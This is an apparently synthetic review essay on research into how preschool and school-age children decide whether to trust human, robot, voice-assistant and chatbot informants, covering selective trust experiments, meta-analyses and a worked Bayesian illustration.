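# How children decide whether to trust and learn from machine informants

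## How children learn from what others tell them, and how trust is measured

Children cannot check most of what they come to know. They learn the shape of the Earth, their own date of birth and the names of nearly all things from what others tell them. Psychologists use "testimony" for a claim that a child accepts or rejects on someone's word, and "informant" for whoever supplies it. Informants are usually parents and teachers, but more recently they have come to include machines: social robots, voice assistants (speaking programs such as Alexa or Google Assistant, usually in a phone or smart speaker) and chatbots (programs that converse in text or speech and today mostly run on large language models). Researchers who study whether children trust these machines have taken most of their methods from earlier work on how children trust people.

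Children show selective trust when they accept claims more readily from some informants than from others because of what they know about those informants. For example, a four-year-old might see a rubber squeegee for the first time and hear one woman call it a "toma" and another call it a "gobi". Nothing about the squeegee favors either word, so to choose one, she has to rely on what she knows about the two women. She may have just heard one of them call a brush a plate.

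### The selective trust task

The standard experiment comes from *Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004). Three- and four-year-olds first watched two informants name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. Both informants then named objects that the children did not know, and they disagreed each time. The experimenter asked the child what each object was called, which is known as the "endorse" question. Endorsement, the child's choice of one informant's answer as the right one, is still the usual measure of trust. The names for the unfamiliar objects were made-up words such as "toma", so children could not answer from their own vocabulary.

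Researchers often pair the endorse question with two others. In the "explicit judgment" question, the experimenter asks which informant was better, or worse, at naming things. The "ask" question came a year later, when Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, had children say whom they would like to ask about a new object before either informant had named it. Many researchers add ask and endorse scores together. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, give a reason for keeping them separate. A child endorsing a name has to decide about only one word, while a child choosing whom to ask has to think about who knows what. In their review of 63 papers and 6,525 children, mostly aged two to six, performance rose with age on the ask question but barely rose on the endorse question.

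Experimenters report group averages, which are easy to misread. If a group picks the accurate informant 65 percent of the time, every child may favor her slightly, picking her on about two trials in three. But the average would also be 65 percent if 30 percent of the children always picked her and the other 70 percent guessed, because guessers pick her half the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.65). In that case, most of the group would show no selective trust. Only individual children's scores can distinguish the two possibilities. Over four trials, about 18 percent of the children would pick the accurate informant every time if they all favored her slightly (0.65 to the fourth power), compared with about 34 percent of the mixed group. In a sample of 20, a common size in this field, that is three or four children compared with seven.

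The 2004 results looked rather like those of the mixed group. Children who could consistently say which informant had been reliable went on to trust her selectively, while the others trusted the informants indiscriminately.

### The ages at which accuracy counts

Koenig and Harris found in 2005 that four-year-olds sought out and endorsed the accurate speaker, while three-year-olds did not. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) made the informants easier to keep track of. The informants stayed in the same seats, the experimenter referred to each by the color of her shirt, and children saw four naming trials instead of three. With these changes, three-year-olds also preferred the informant who had made no mistakes, so the earlier result may have been due partly to the difficulty of the task.

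Almost no one misnames every object, so Pasquini and colleagues also varied how often each informant was right. The table shows the percentage of trials on which children endorsed the more accurate informant; guessing would give 50 percent.

| Accuracy of the two informants | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% against 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% against 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% against 0% | 50% | 80% |

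In the bottom row, three-year-olds did not prefer an informant who was right three times out of four to one who was always wrong. Some of them objected when the experimenter asked which informant was not very good, because they thought neither was good. They seem to have sorted informants by whether they had made any mistakes at all. Corriveau and colleagues (2009) reached a similar conclusion by adding a neutral informant. Three-year-olds preferred the neutral informant to an inaccurate one, but did not prefer an accurate informant to the neutral one, which suggests that they expected people to be accurate.

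Four-year-olds might have succeeded by using two crude rules, trusting whoever is always right and distrusting whoever is always wrong. Pasquini and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which one informant was right 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, so that neither rule applied. Four-year-olds showed no preference when choosing whom to ask, but they still endorsed the more accurate informant, so they were apparently keeping some sort of count. Children did not need to reason about mistaken beliefs to be selective, since those who failed every question on a standard test of whether they understood that people can believe false things were still selective overall.

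Researchers disagree about how much thought lies behind such choices. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that children may just pay more attention to a speaker whose words match what they see, and so learn her new words better. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested this by reversing the order. Forty-two five-year-olds first heard two strangers disagree about which of two objects was the "mido", and only afterward learned which stranger named things correctly. The speakers' reliability therefore could not have affected the children's attention when they heard the new word. Even so, 69 percent chose the object that the reliable speaker had picked out, and 74 percent did so when the speakers were no longer in view. Of the 29 children who chose correctly on the first of these tests, 16 gave the speaker's reliability as their reason. This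 is decent evidence that five-year-olds reason about whom to trust, but it does not settle what three-year-olds do.

Younger children can show some skill in choosing whom to ask. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe experiments in which children from age three went to someone good at naming things to learn a toy's name, and to someone good at fixing things to have the toy repaired. They also describe children who expected nice people to be knowledgeable, which is a much less precise way of choosing.

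In all these experiments, researchers show the child each informant's track record before asking her to choose. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2021), in *Development of strategic social information seeking*, object that this reveals little about whether children can work out for themselves who would be useful. They gave 218 children aged three to eight a locked box and a choice of four demonstrators, only some of whom had access to a box that would help. Appropriate choices rose with age, and seven- and eight-year-olds did particularly well. A child who asks a smart speaker a question is closer to this situation than to the classic task, because nobody has first shown her how accurately the device names objects.

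When children don't know how accurate a speaker has been, they use other signs to decide whom to trust. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (2026), they relied more on informative statements that they could not verify than on uninformative ones that were bound to be true. Later they preferred to learn new names from the speakers who had been informative. By age five, the preference was significant on every measure. If this carries over to machines, children will place some trust in a chatbot that answers at length before anyone has checked its answers.

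### Familiar teachers and other social cues

Accuracy, expertise and confidence are epistemic cues, which indicate how much an informant knows. Familiarity, kindness and being human are social cues, which indicate who the informant is to the child. In ordinary life, both kinds of cue usually favor the same informant. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, made them conflict in a study of 61 children aged three to five. The children watched films of two teachers, one from their own school or classroom and one unfamiliar.

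At first, children of all ages preferred their own teacher to an unfamiliar one, both when choosing whom to ask and when choosing whose answer to endorse. Then one teacher named four everyday objects correctly and the other named all four incorrectly. For half the children, the familiar teacher made the errors. The table shows how often children endorsed the familiar teacher's claims about new objects before and after this naming task.

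| Age | Familiar teacher accurate | Familiar teacher inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% before, 61% after | 66% before, 57% after |
| 4 | 63% before, 93% after | 68% before, 52% after |
| 5 | 71% before, 88% after | 79% before, 15% after |

Five-year-olds almost completely stopped trusting their own teacher after she misnamed everyday objects, while three-year-olds trusted her nearly as much as before. Four-year-olds trusted an accurate teacher more, but their loss of trust in an inaccurate one was too small to be statistically reliable. With about ten children in each cell, the study could easily have missed a real drop. Every child had named the objects correctly while the teacher was getting them wrong, so the three-year-olds knew that a brush was not a plate, but they kept trusting the teacher who said it was. When the experimenter asked why a teacher had made a mistake, children were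 somewhat more likely to say that a familiar teacher was "just pretending" than that an unfamiliar one was, though this difference was statistically marginal.

*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2019) reports three meta-analyses covering 51 studies and 88 experiments with three- to six-year-olds. Children favored knowledgeable informants and informants with positive social characteristics, and both effects were medium to large. When the two cues conflicted, children aged four to six consistently and selectively endorsed a knowledgeable informant with a negative social trait over a less knowledgeable one with a positive trait, but three-year-olds did not.

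This holds for which answer children endorse, but the same meta-analysis found no overall preference about whom to ask when the cues conflicted, as Sobel and Finiasz point out. Children may be better at picking the right answer out of two than at deciding whom to ask, which is a large part of the problem when machines are among the possible informants.

Tong and colleagues found that four-year-olds were better than three-year-olds at endorsing knowledgeable informants, while Sobel and Finiasz found almost no trend with age. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from which experiments each review counted. Tong and colleagues included only experiments with two informants. Sobel and Finiasz also included experiments with one, and gave each group of children the same weight regardless of size. When Sobel and Finiasz looked separately at tests in which children heard two conflicting names,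 they also found that children under four performed near chance and older children performed clearly above it.

A harder problem is that the two kinds of cue overlap. A native accent marks a speaker as a member of the child's group, but it is also fair evidence that she knows the local words. Similarly, a child who prefers a person to a robot may feel closer to people, or may have noticed that people know more about most things.

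### One informant instead of two

Outside the classic task, children seldom hear two people give different names for the same object within seconds of each other. They usually hear a single claim and either believe it or don't. In the single-informant task, one informant with a known record makes a claim, and the experimenter observes whether the child accepts it. This measures acceptance, whereas the classic task measures preference. The two can differ without being inconsistent. For example, a child might always choose her teacher over a robot, but still believe whatever the robot tells her when the teacher is out of the room.

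Vanderbilt, Heyman and Liu's *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* (2014) reports three experiments of this kind with 182 three- and four-year-olds. Children who had seen only an inaccurate informant still relied on her, but they became selective after watching her contradict an accurate one. Similarly, in *Young Children's Reliance on Information From Inaccurate Informants*, children were as likely to extend a label to new objects when it came from an inaccurate speaker as when it came from an accurate one.

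Sobel and Finiasz, whose review includes the experiments of Vanderbilt and colleagues, did not find the pattern across the wider literature. In their data, two- and three-year-olds did slightly better after meeting one informant than two (roughly 67 versus 61 percent, converted from log-odds). So it would be too strong to say that children need a contrast to doubt someone, though a contrast probably helps in some procedures and not in others.

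Another version tests whether children believe an informant over what they saw themselves. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy in one place and then heard the adult say it was somewhere else. Four- and five-year-olds searched where they had seen it hidden, but most three-year-olds searched where the adult said it was. Three-year-olds seem especially inclined to trust speech. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), Jaswal, Croft and colleagues misled three-year-olds about the location of a sticker, either by telling them the wrong place or by putting an arrow on it. Children who saw the arrow quickly learned to search in the other place, while those who heard the false claim kept searching where they were told.

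### Machines in the informant's place

In principle, it is simple to replace one of the women with a machine. In *Living in a digital ecology*, for example, three- and four-year-olds took the classic task with voice assistants and robots as well as humans, and they trusted the machines more if the machines had been accurate before. The conclusions anyone can draw from such an experiment depend a good deal on what the machine was and who was operating it.

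Some researchers use a commercial product, such as Alexa or ChatGPT, so their results concern something that children meet at home or at school. But the researchers cannot get the product to make mistakes on cue or change only its voice, and its maker may update it halfway through the study. If children believe the product, the reason might be its fluency, its speed or what their parents have said about it.

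Other researchers build a prototype. This lets them compare two versions that differ in a single feature, such as a tutor that asks follow-up questions and one that does not, and attribute any difference in the children's responses to that feature. Products on sale may lack the feature or have a version that works less well.

In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person operates a machine that the child believes is acting by itself. Every child can hear the same script with the same mistakes at the same moments, as the selective trust task requires. Such experiments show how children respond to a machine that behaves in a certain way, but not how often real machines behave that way or whether they would understand a four-year-old's speech. Robots operated this way used to converse more easily than any product could. Now that commercial chatbots converse freely, the setup looks less artificial,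 but the script still cannot stand in for a system that composes a new answer each time.

To test whether children treat machines differently from people, a researcher needs to compare a machine with a human informant who says the same things. To test whether a friendly voice raises trust, she needs two machines that differ only in how friendly the voice is. Researchers can learn from surveys and logs of children's conversations what children do with a device at home, but not why. A correlation between heavy use of voice assistants and high trust in them could equally mean that use increases trust or that children who trust the assistants use them more.

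### What children say about their trust

Researchers can also ask older children directly how much they trust machines. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire called the K-AI Trust Scale at a primary school in Italy. They first gave 289 children aged 9 to 11 an adult questionnaire on the general tendency to trust technology, which teachers had helped simplify. This version was only moderately reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items of a scale are related, was .60, and .64 after the researchers removed the weakest item, while the usual minimum is about .70.

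Then 85 of the children each spent a few minutes speaking to ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 version of OpenAI's chatbot, on a laptop. They gave it at least two math problems of their own choosing. Afterward they answered new questions, such as whether intelligent systems can make mistakes and whether systems like ChatGPT are useful. Their answers averaged 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was .46 at first, rose to .67 when the researchers reversed the scoring of two items, and reached .70 when they dropped three items.

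The scale fills a gap, because nearly all earlier trust questionnaires were for adults. It is a limited measure of whom children believe, because it combines safety, usefulness, fairness and the handling of personal data into one score, and a child may find a chatbot fun and safe without believing its arithmetic. The chatbot also got some problems wrong, partly because the hall was noisy, so its accuracy differed from child to child. Most researchers and designers hope for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how often a source is right on that kind of question. Overtrust is relying on a source more than its accuracy warrants. A general score cannot distinguish calibrated trust from overtrust without a separate measure of the machine's accuracy.

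Single questions have the same problem. Ragone and colleagues asked the larger group whether what a voice assistant says is always true. About half answered "sometimes", 17 percent said yes, 18 percent said no, and the rest had never thought about it. "Sometimes" is a sensible answer, but it doesn't show how a child will respond to the next thing Alexa tells her.

Corriveau and Harris found direct evidence that children's judgments of a teacher's accuracy can diverge from their willingness to endorse that teacher's answers. When the familiar teacher had been wrong about everything, three-year-olds at first judged the teachers' accuracy correctly 67 percent of the time but continued to endorse the familiar one. After four more objects, only 27 percent of their judgments were correct. Their memory of the errors seems to have shifted to suit their preference.

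Older children can know that a speaker is inaccurate and still learn words from that speaker. In *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity*, Banerjee and Gangopadhyay (2026) had an accurate and an inaccurate speaker teach new words to 24 children aged four to seven. All 24 could say which speaker was accurate. Tested shortly afterward on new names for new objects, they picked the right object 61 percent of the time for the accurate speaker's words and 71 percent for the inaccurate speaker's, both better than guessing. The sample was too small to detect a modest difference between the speakers. Both speakers had also named the same objects, so the children could learn one speaker's word without rejecting the other's.

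## Whether children count a robot's past accuracy

Preschoolers take a machine's past accuracy into account. After hearing a robot or computer name familiar objects, children are usually more willing to learn new words from it if it named them correctly. Results differ when researchers compare machines with people. In some experiments, young children forgave a person's mistakes but not a robot's. In others they treated the two alike, and in one they tended to favor the robot. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers often made different comparisons. Age also explains some of it, because five-year-olds are much less forgiving of a person's mistakes than three-year-olds are.

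### Two machines with different records

The simplest test compares two machines, so that children cannot prefer an informant for being human. In *Children show selective trust in technological informants* (Danovitch and Alzahabi, 2013), one computer gave children aged three to five correct information about familiar objects, and another gave them incorrect information. When the children needed information about new objects, they relied on the computer that had been right.

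In *Young children treat robots as informants* (2016), Breazeal, Harris and colleagues introduced 17 children aged three to five to two furry robots called DragonBots, which hidden operators controlled. The experiment varied how attentive the robots seemed, not how accurate they were. One robot looked at whoever was speaking. The other moved just as much but at random moments, and looked in random directions except when it was talking. When an unfamiliar animal appeared, 14 of the 17 children chose to ask the attentive robot what it was called. Eleven accepted that robot's name for the animal, three accepted the other robot's, and three accepted neither. This difference in endorsement just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one more child accepting the attentive robot's name would have put it well past the threshold. As far as the researchers could tell from stickers,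 drawings and wishes to play again, children did not like the attentive robot any better. So a machine's manner can affect which one children ask even when neither has made a mistake, and researchers studying accuracy have to keep manner constant.

In *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, Brink and Wellman (2018) varied the accuracy of the machines that taught 102 three-year-olds names for new objects. The children learned from either a pair of social robots or a pair of inanimate machines. They trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, and more so if they thought the devices had minds of their own. This shows that three-year-olds can use a robot's past accuracy to decide whether to trust it when no human informant is available.

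In *What? That's Not a Chair!*, Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019) tested whether children consider a robot's past accuracy when learning new words from it. They put two identical Nao robots on a table in front of 17 children aged three to five at a daycare in Winnipeg. Nao is a humanoid robot about 58 centimeters tall, and most of the later studies used it too. A research assistant operated both robots. One robot named a ball, a car, a dog and a plate correctly, and the other named them incorrectly. Each robot then used the same made-up word, such as "ferber", for a different unfamiliar object, and the experimenter asked the child for the object with that name. Children handed over the accurate robot's object 71 percent of the time, reliably more often than chance.

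Two other tests in the same session gave different results. In one, the two robots again used the same name, "gilly", for different objects, but the experimenter asked for a "cheena". A child who believes the accurate robot about which object is the gilly should hand over the other one. The children did not do this reliably, perhaps because it takes an extra step of reasoning. In the other test, the robots disagreed about where to put a basket of toys. The children split almost evenly the first time, but the second time 13 of the 17 followed the robot that had misnamed everything. The researchers reported no significant effect, though a binomial test on 13 out of 17 gives a p-value of about .05. With so few children, this result could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign here that a robot's naming errors made children less willing to do what it told them.

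### An accurate robot against a mistaken person

Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *People Do Not Always Know Best*, tested whom children trust when a robot is more accurate than a person but everything else favors the person. Canadian three- and five-year-olds watched a video over Zoom of the robot Nao and a young woman sitting side by side. The woman called a car a book, a ball a shoe and a cup a dog, while the robot named each correctly, according to the university's news release, *Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human*. Both then gave made-up names to things like a roll of twine and the top of a turkey baster.

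Five-year-olds endorsed the names the robot gave significantly more often than the woman's, although they knew that the robot, Nao, was mechanical inside. Three-year-olds endorsed both about equally. The researchers got the same results when they repeated the experiment with new children and Cozmo, a small truck-shaped robot. The five-year-olds' willingness to learn from a robot evidently did not depend on its having a humanlike body.

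The result for the three-year-olds is harder to interpret. They may not have noticed who was right and guessed. They may have noticed, but their attachment to the human offset her mistakes. Or some may have always picked the robot and others always the woman. Any of these would produce a tie, and the experiment had no condition with an accurate woman and an inaccurate robot, which might have distinguished between them.

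In *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024), three-year-olds saw a robot point at a transparent box with a toy in it and a human point at an empty one. The two then pointed at different opaque boxes, and the child had to find a hidden toy. The children asked the robot for help more often than the human, and they correctly said that the robot had been the accurate one. But when choosing a box, they followed the two equally. At least in this experiment, three-year-olds noticed the robot's better record but did not act on it when the human disagreed.

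This pattern is the reverse of the one in Tong and colleagues' meta-analysis of children's trust in people, where conflicting cues muddled the choice of whom to ask more than the choice of whose answer to endorse. The difference may be because children can ask the robot for help without contradicting anyone, but to follow its pointing they have to treat the person as wrong.

### One informant at a time

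Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, gave 120 Singaporean children aged three to five a single informant rather than a choice of informants. The informant, either a Nao robot or a woman, named familiar objects either correctly or incorrectly. The informant then named new objects, and the researchers measured how willing the children were to accept those names. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman matched her movements to the robot's, and an experimenter sat next to the child to ask the questions so that the child would not feel pressed to agree with the informant.

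Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. When the informants made errors, older children distrusted both similarly, but younger children (below the median age of 4.58 years) distrusted the robot more than the woman.

This could explain the tie among the three-year-olds in the study by Baumann and colleagues. If young children partly overlook a person's errors, they may trust an inaccurate woman about as much as an accurate robot.

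The age difference in Singapore calls for some caution, because two kinds of informant, two kinds of record and two age groups make eight cells, with only about 15 children in each. An earlier conference abstract by Li and Yow, *Do children really have a trust bias?*, seems to describe the same 120 children. It reports only that they trusted the inaccurate robot less than the inaccurate human, and doesn't mention age. But the news article *robots or humans who do kids really trust* (2024) quotes the researchers as having hypothesized that children would rely more on accuracy as they got older, which makes the age difference more credible than if it had been unexpected.

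*Living in a digital ecology* (Geng and two coauthors, 2025) is the closest thing to a second test, and it includes voice assistants. The researchers randomly assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, with an average age of four years and one month, to an accurate or inaccurate voice assistant, robot or human, with about 30 children in each of the six conditions. Children trusted the accurate voice assistants and robots and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they generally trusted humans, including those who had been wrong.

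This result was expected for human informants, because Vanderbilt and colleagues had already found that three- and four-year-olds keep relying on an inaccurate person if they have met nobody better. The studies from Singapore and China show that young children are less willing to keep relying on an inaccurate machine. The speaker in the voice assistant condition had no face or limbs, so this difference does not depend on a robot looking strange.

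### When the person and the robot are both right

Experiments with a single informant cannot show which of two accurate sources a child would choose. Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, tested this with 111 children aged three to six, who watched videos of a human and a robot naming objects. Both informants were accurate for some children, only the human was accurate for others, and only the robot was accurate for the rest.

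*Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) reports that children preferred to ask whichever informant had been accurate and to endorse that informant's new names. When both the human and the robot had been accurate, the children leaned toward the robot. They also favored the robot in most of the social questions, which included whom they would like as a friend or teacher and whom they would tell a secret to.

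The children tended to pick out an inaccurate human, but not an inaccurate robot, as doing things on purpose. Making mistakes did not necessarily make a robot less appealing as a companion, so how much children trusted it as an informant was partly separate from how much they liked it as a friend.

According to Dolan, younger children had the stronger preference for the robot, while older ones increasingly preferred the human, especially when the human had been accurate. The age trend ran the other way in the Canadian experiment, where only the five-year-olds favored the robot, which was always the accurate informant. Both patterns could arise if older children attend more to accuracy, since they would then choose the robot in the Canadian experiment and the human when only the human was right. This would not explain any shift toward the human when both were accurate.

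It also doesn't fit easily with *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, in which four-year-olds preferred to get information from a human and five-year-olds showed a growing preference for a technological source. But that experiment involved a different kind of device, and as children get older they may well expect more of an information machine and find a small talking robot less appealing.

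### Why the results seem to conflict

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Li and Yow measured whether children accepted a claim, while Stower and colleagues measured which of two claims they chose. The equal trust in Singapore is compatible with the preference for the robot, because a child who believes both informants might still pick the robot because it is more fun.

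If every child sees an accurate robot and an inaccurate human, researchers cannot tell how much of a child's choice comes from accuracy and how much from a liking for robots or people. Stower and colleagues showed some children an inaccurate robot and an accurate human instead, which makes their evidence on accuracy more convincing. A general fondness for robots would lead children to choose the robot more often in every pairing, but it would not make them switch to the human when only the human was right.

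The studies also differ in which ages they count as young. In Singapore, the younger group included children up to about four years and seven months old. The Chinese children were three and four, and the Canadian children were three or five. The main result from Stower and colleagues pools children from three to six, which can hide a change in the middle of that range.

This change probably takes place between the ages of three and five. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) found it again with informants that did not speak. Across two studies, three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to endorse a competent robot over an incompetent human, while five-year-olds endorsed the accurate robot even though it showed few signs of having a mind. This is a conference poster from May 2026, and its abstract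 gives no sample sizes or percentages. It shares three authors with the 2023 study, so it is not an independent replication, but it shows that the pattern is not limited to word learning.

The change between three and five may be mostly a growing readiness to doubt people, and is probably not specific to robots. Pasquini and colleagues found that with two human informants, three-year-olds are also less inclined than four-year-olds to hold past mistakes against someone. Corriveau and Harris found that five-year-olds stopped trusting a familiar teacher who had made mistakes, while three-year-olds did not. Three-year-olds seem to have trouble distrusting a person who has been wrong, but Brink and Wellman's study of 102 children suggests that they have less trouble distrusting a machine.

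### A worked illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers can show how one set of expectations might produce several of these results.

Suppose a child expects people to name things correctly 80 percent of the time, as firmly as if she had already heard them give 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Statisticians write this expectation as a Beta(16, 4) distribution. She has met few robots, and her expectation of them is only as firm as if she had heard two right answers and two wrong ones, or Beta(2, 2). Each new answer adds one to the count of right or wrong answers, and the accuracy she expects next is the number of right answers divided by the total.

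Now she hears four answers from each informant. If all four are wrong, the share of right answers she expects falls from 0.80 to 0.67 (16 out of 24) for the person and from 0.50 to 0.25 (2 out of 8) for the robot. If all four are right, it rises to 0.83 (20 out of 24) for the person and 0.75 (6 out of 8) for the robot. The same four mistakes therefore lower her expectations of the robot more than her expectations of the person. The person would have to make 13 mistakes in a row, and the robot only one, before she expected more wrong answers than right ones.

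These figures describe what the child believes, and predicting her choices requires another assumption. If she always chose the informant she expected to be more accurate, she would pick an accurate robot (0.75) over an inaccurate person (0.67) every time. If she instead chose each informant in proportion to its expected accuracy, she would pick the robot on 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.67), or 53 percent, of trials, which is indistinguishable from guessing in an experiment of ordinary size. The table applies this proportional rule to other pairs.

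| Informants | Expected accuracy | Predicted choice | What children did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate robot, inaccurate person | 0.75, 0.67 | Robot, 53% | No preference at 3, robot preferred at 5 (Baumann and colleagues) |
| Accurate person, inaccurate robot | 0.83, 0.25 | Person, 77% | Person preferred (Stower and colleagues) |
| Accurate person, accurate robot | 0.83, 0.75 | Person, 53% | Leaned toward the robot (Stower and colleagues) |
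| Accurate robot, inaccurate robot | 0.75, 0.25 | Accurate robot, 75% | Accurate robot, 71% (Geiskkovitch and colleagues) |
| Accurate person, inaccurate person | 0.83, 0.67 | Accurate person, 56% | Accurate person, 67% at 3 and 88% at 4 (Pasquini and colleagues) |

The model fits the youngest children's results well. It reproduces the tie in Canada and the results of the experiments with one informant, in which younger Singaporean children and the Chinese preschoolers kept trusting a mistaken person but stopped trusting a mistaken machine, and trusted accurate people and accurate machines about equally.

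The model does badly with older children. To match five-year-olds, the child's expectation of people has to be easier to change, though it need not be lower. With a Beta(4, 1) prior, the simulated child still expects people to be right 80 percent of the time, but four mistakes lower this to 4 out of 9, or 0.44. She then picks the accurate robot over the inaccurate person on 63 percent of trials. She still expects a mistaken person to be right more often than a mistaken robot (0.44 against 0.25). The older children in Singapore did not show this difference, though a gap of that size would be easy to miss with 15 children per group.

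The model also predicts a slight preference for the person when both informants are accurate, the opposite of what Stower and colleagues found. One fix is to assume that the child has high but uncertain expectations of robots. If her expectation is again worth four answers, but with 90 percent of them right, then four correct names raise it to 0.95, above the accurate person's 0.83. Four mistakes lower it to 0.45, below the inaccurate person's 0.67. This child prefers an accurate robot to an accurate person yet forgives an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate person, so those two findings do not contradict each other. But a model with this many adjustable numbers can fit nearly any result, so the fit alone is not evidence that children think this way.

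A better test would measure children's expectations before they see any record. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) did this with 168 children aged four to seven, who played an online word-guessing game with the robot Nao or a woman. The children had no information about how much their partner knew, so the first round showed their initial trust. The partner suggested the right word in four rounds and the wrong word in the next four, and the children learned after each round whether the answer was correct. Older children were less trusting than younger ones, and they became even more skeptical after errors. Adults playing the same game were more trusting than the older children, so skepticism does not increase steadily with age.

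The calculation also assumes that a mistake means the same thing whoever makes it. The answers that Stower and colleagues collected give some reason to doubt this. A woman who calls a car a book on purpose presumably knows what a car is, so a young child might take it as a joke and expect her to be serious next time. A robot that does the same is more likely to strike the child as ignorant or broken, and the child has no reason to think otherwise when the objects change. On this account, children forgive people because they interpret human errors differently from robot errors, which doesn't require a firm prior belief that people are accurate.

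The two explanations make different predictions. If children forgive a person's mistakes because they already believe people are reliable, enough mistakes should overcome that belief, and children who have spent time with an accurate robot should begin to forgive robots too. If children forgive her because they think her mistakes are deliberate, they should trust her less when it is clear that she really thought the car was a book. Five-year-olds complicate the second explanation, because they are probably better than three-year-olds at recognizing deliberate mistakes but are less forgiving. They may reason that someone who gives wrong names on purpose is not worth listening to, even if she knows the right ones.

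### All-or-nothing records, screens and novelty

It is still unclear whether children count a robot's correct answers. In most of these experiments, an informant was right about every familiar object or wrong about every one, so a child could respond correctly by noticing a single mistake, as three-year-olds seem to do with people. To test whether children count, researchers would have to compare a robot that is right three times out of four with one that is right once out of four, as Pasquini and colleagues did with human informants. Flanagan and colleagues designed a game that comes closer to this test because the partner's accuracy changed halfway through, but it changed from always right to always wrong. Real devices seldom misname a familiar object like a ball, but they occasionally make mistakes about things that preschoolers cannot check, and these results don't show how children would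 respond to such mistakes.

Nearly all the experiments used names for objects. Names are an unusual kind of fact because a name is correct if the people around the child use it, so any competent speaker is an authority. A robot that names a mushroom correctly may still be wrong about whether it is safe to eat. The pointing studies extend the findings to the location of a toy, but the basket task of Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggests that they may not extend to instructions. According to Asia Research News, future studies could look at how children learn to use tools or judge emotional expressions.

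Another limitation is that Baumann and colleagues, Li and Yow, Stower and colleagues, and Flanagan and colleagues all showed children recordings. This keeps the informants' behavior constant, but a recorded person cannot look at or respond to a child who is speaking, and Breazeal and colleagues found that this sort of attention affects whom children ask. Recording therefore removes something that people normally do better than robots, and may make the two seem more alike than they would in a classroom. In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) had preschool and school-age children play in person with either a human or a humanoid robot, and studied how the children gained, lost and regained trust. They found no substantial differences overall between trust in the human and trust in the robot. This is somewhat reassuring, but the game did not test whether children trusted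 their partner to know the right word.

A robot's novelty can cause problems when children meet it in person. Of the 21 children Geiskkovitch and colleagues recruited, two were too shy to interact with the robots and one was afraid of them. Other children are fascinated, and Dolan notes that their fascination may have inflated the preference for the robot in the study by Stower and colleagues. A session of a few minutes is too short to show what happens when the fascination fades.

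Novelty may also have made children less forgiving of the robot's mistakes in Singapore, where Li and Yow collected their data in 2017 and 2018. A three-year-old then had probably heard people name things correctly thousands of times and had never heard a robot do so, which is a reasonable basis for forgiving a person's mistakes but not a robot's. Asia Research News suggests that children with more exposure to smart machines could come to see robots as reliable sources. Three-year-olds who have grown up with a talking device at home may already be more forgiving of its mistakes, though the Chinese preschoolers in the 2025 study still held errors against voice assistants.

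## What children think the machine is, and what that does to trust

A three-year-old who forgives a woman for calling a car a book, but not a robot for the same mistake, presumably has some idea of how the two differ. Most children past preschool age say that a voice assistant or robot is not alive, but many believe it can think. That belief seems to affect learning more than whether the machine looks human or seems to have feelings, though few experiments have tested this directly.

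### Device, person or something in between

Xu and Warschauer (2020) asked children aged three to six what Google Assistant was after they had talked with it. Most called it a device, a machine or a phone, while 17 percent called it a human or a girl. Others chose neither and described it as magic or as "like a human but not a human". All the six-year-olds thought it was an artifact, and only three-year-olds took it for a living being. Festerling and Siraj (2020) heard more technical answers about Alexa from six- to ten-year-olds, who mentioned computer chips and hard disks. Some reasoned that a machine could never be more intelligent than the people who made it.

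In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 a "SmartBot" that wrote stories and made pictures on request. Ninety-five percent said it was not alive, but the children disagreed on questions such as whether it thought for itself. They also could not tell AI-generated texts and pictures from human ones, answering correctly 49 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Children's opinions of machines can affect their trust in a text only if they know a machine wrote it.

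The in-between answers have led some researchers to propose that these machines form a category of their own. *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011) suggests that robots with humanlike personalities may be a new basic kind of thing, neither living being nor ordinary artifact. Kahn and colleagues (2012) found some support for this when 9-, 12- and 15-year-olds watched an experimenter put the robot Robovie in a closet while it protested that this was unfair. The children generally thought that Robovie deserved fair treatment but also that people could buy and sell it, a combination few people would apply to either a person or a household appliance. *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life* (Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg, 2022) extends the question to voice assistants, which have no body but use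 language much as people do.

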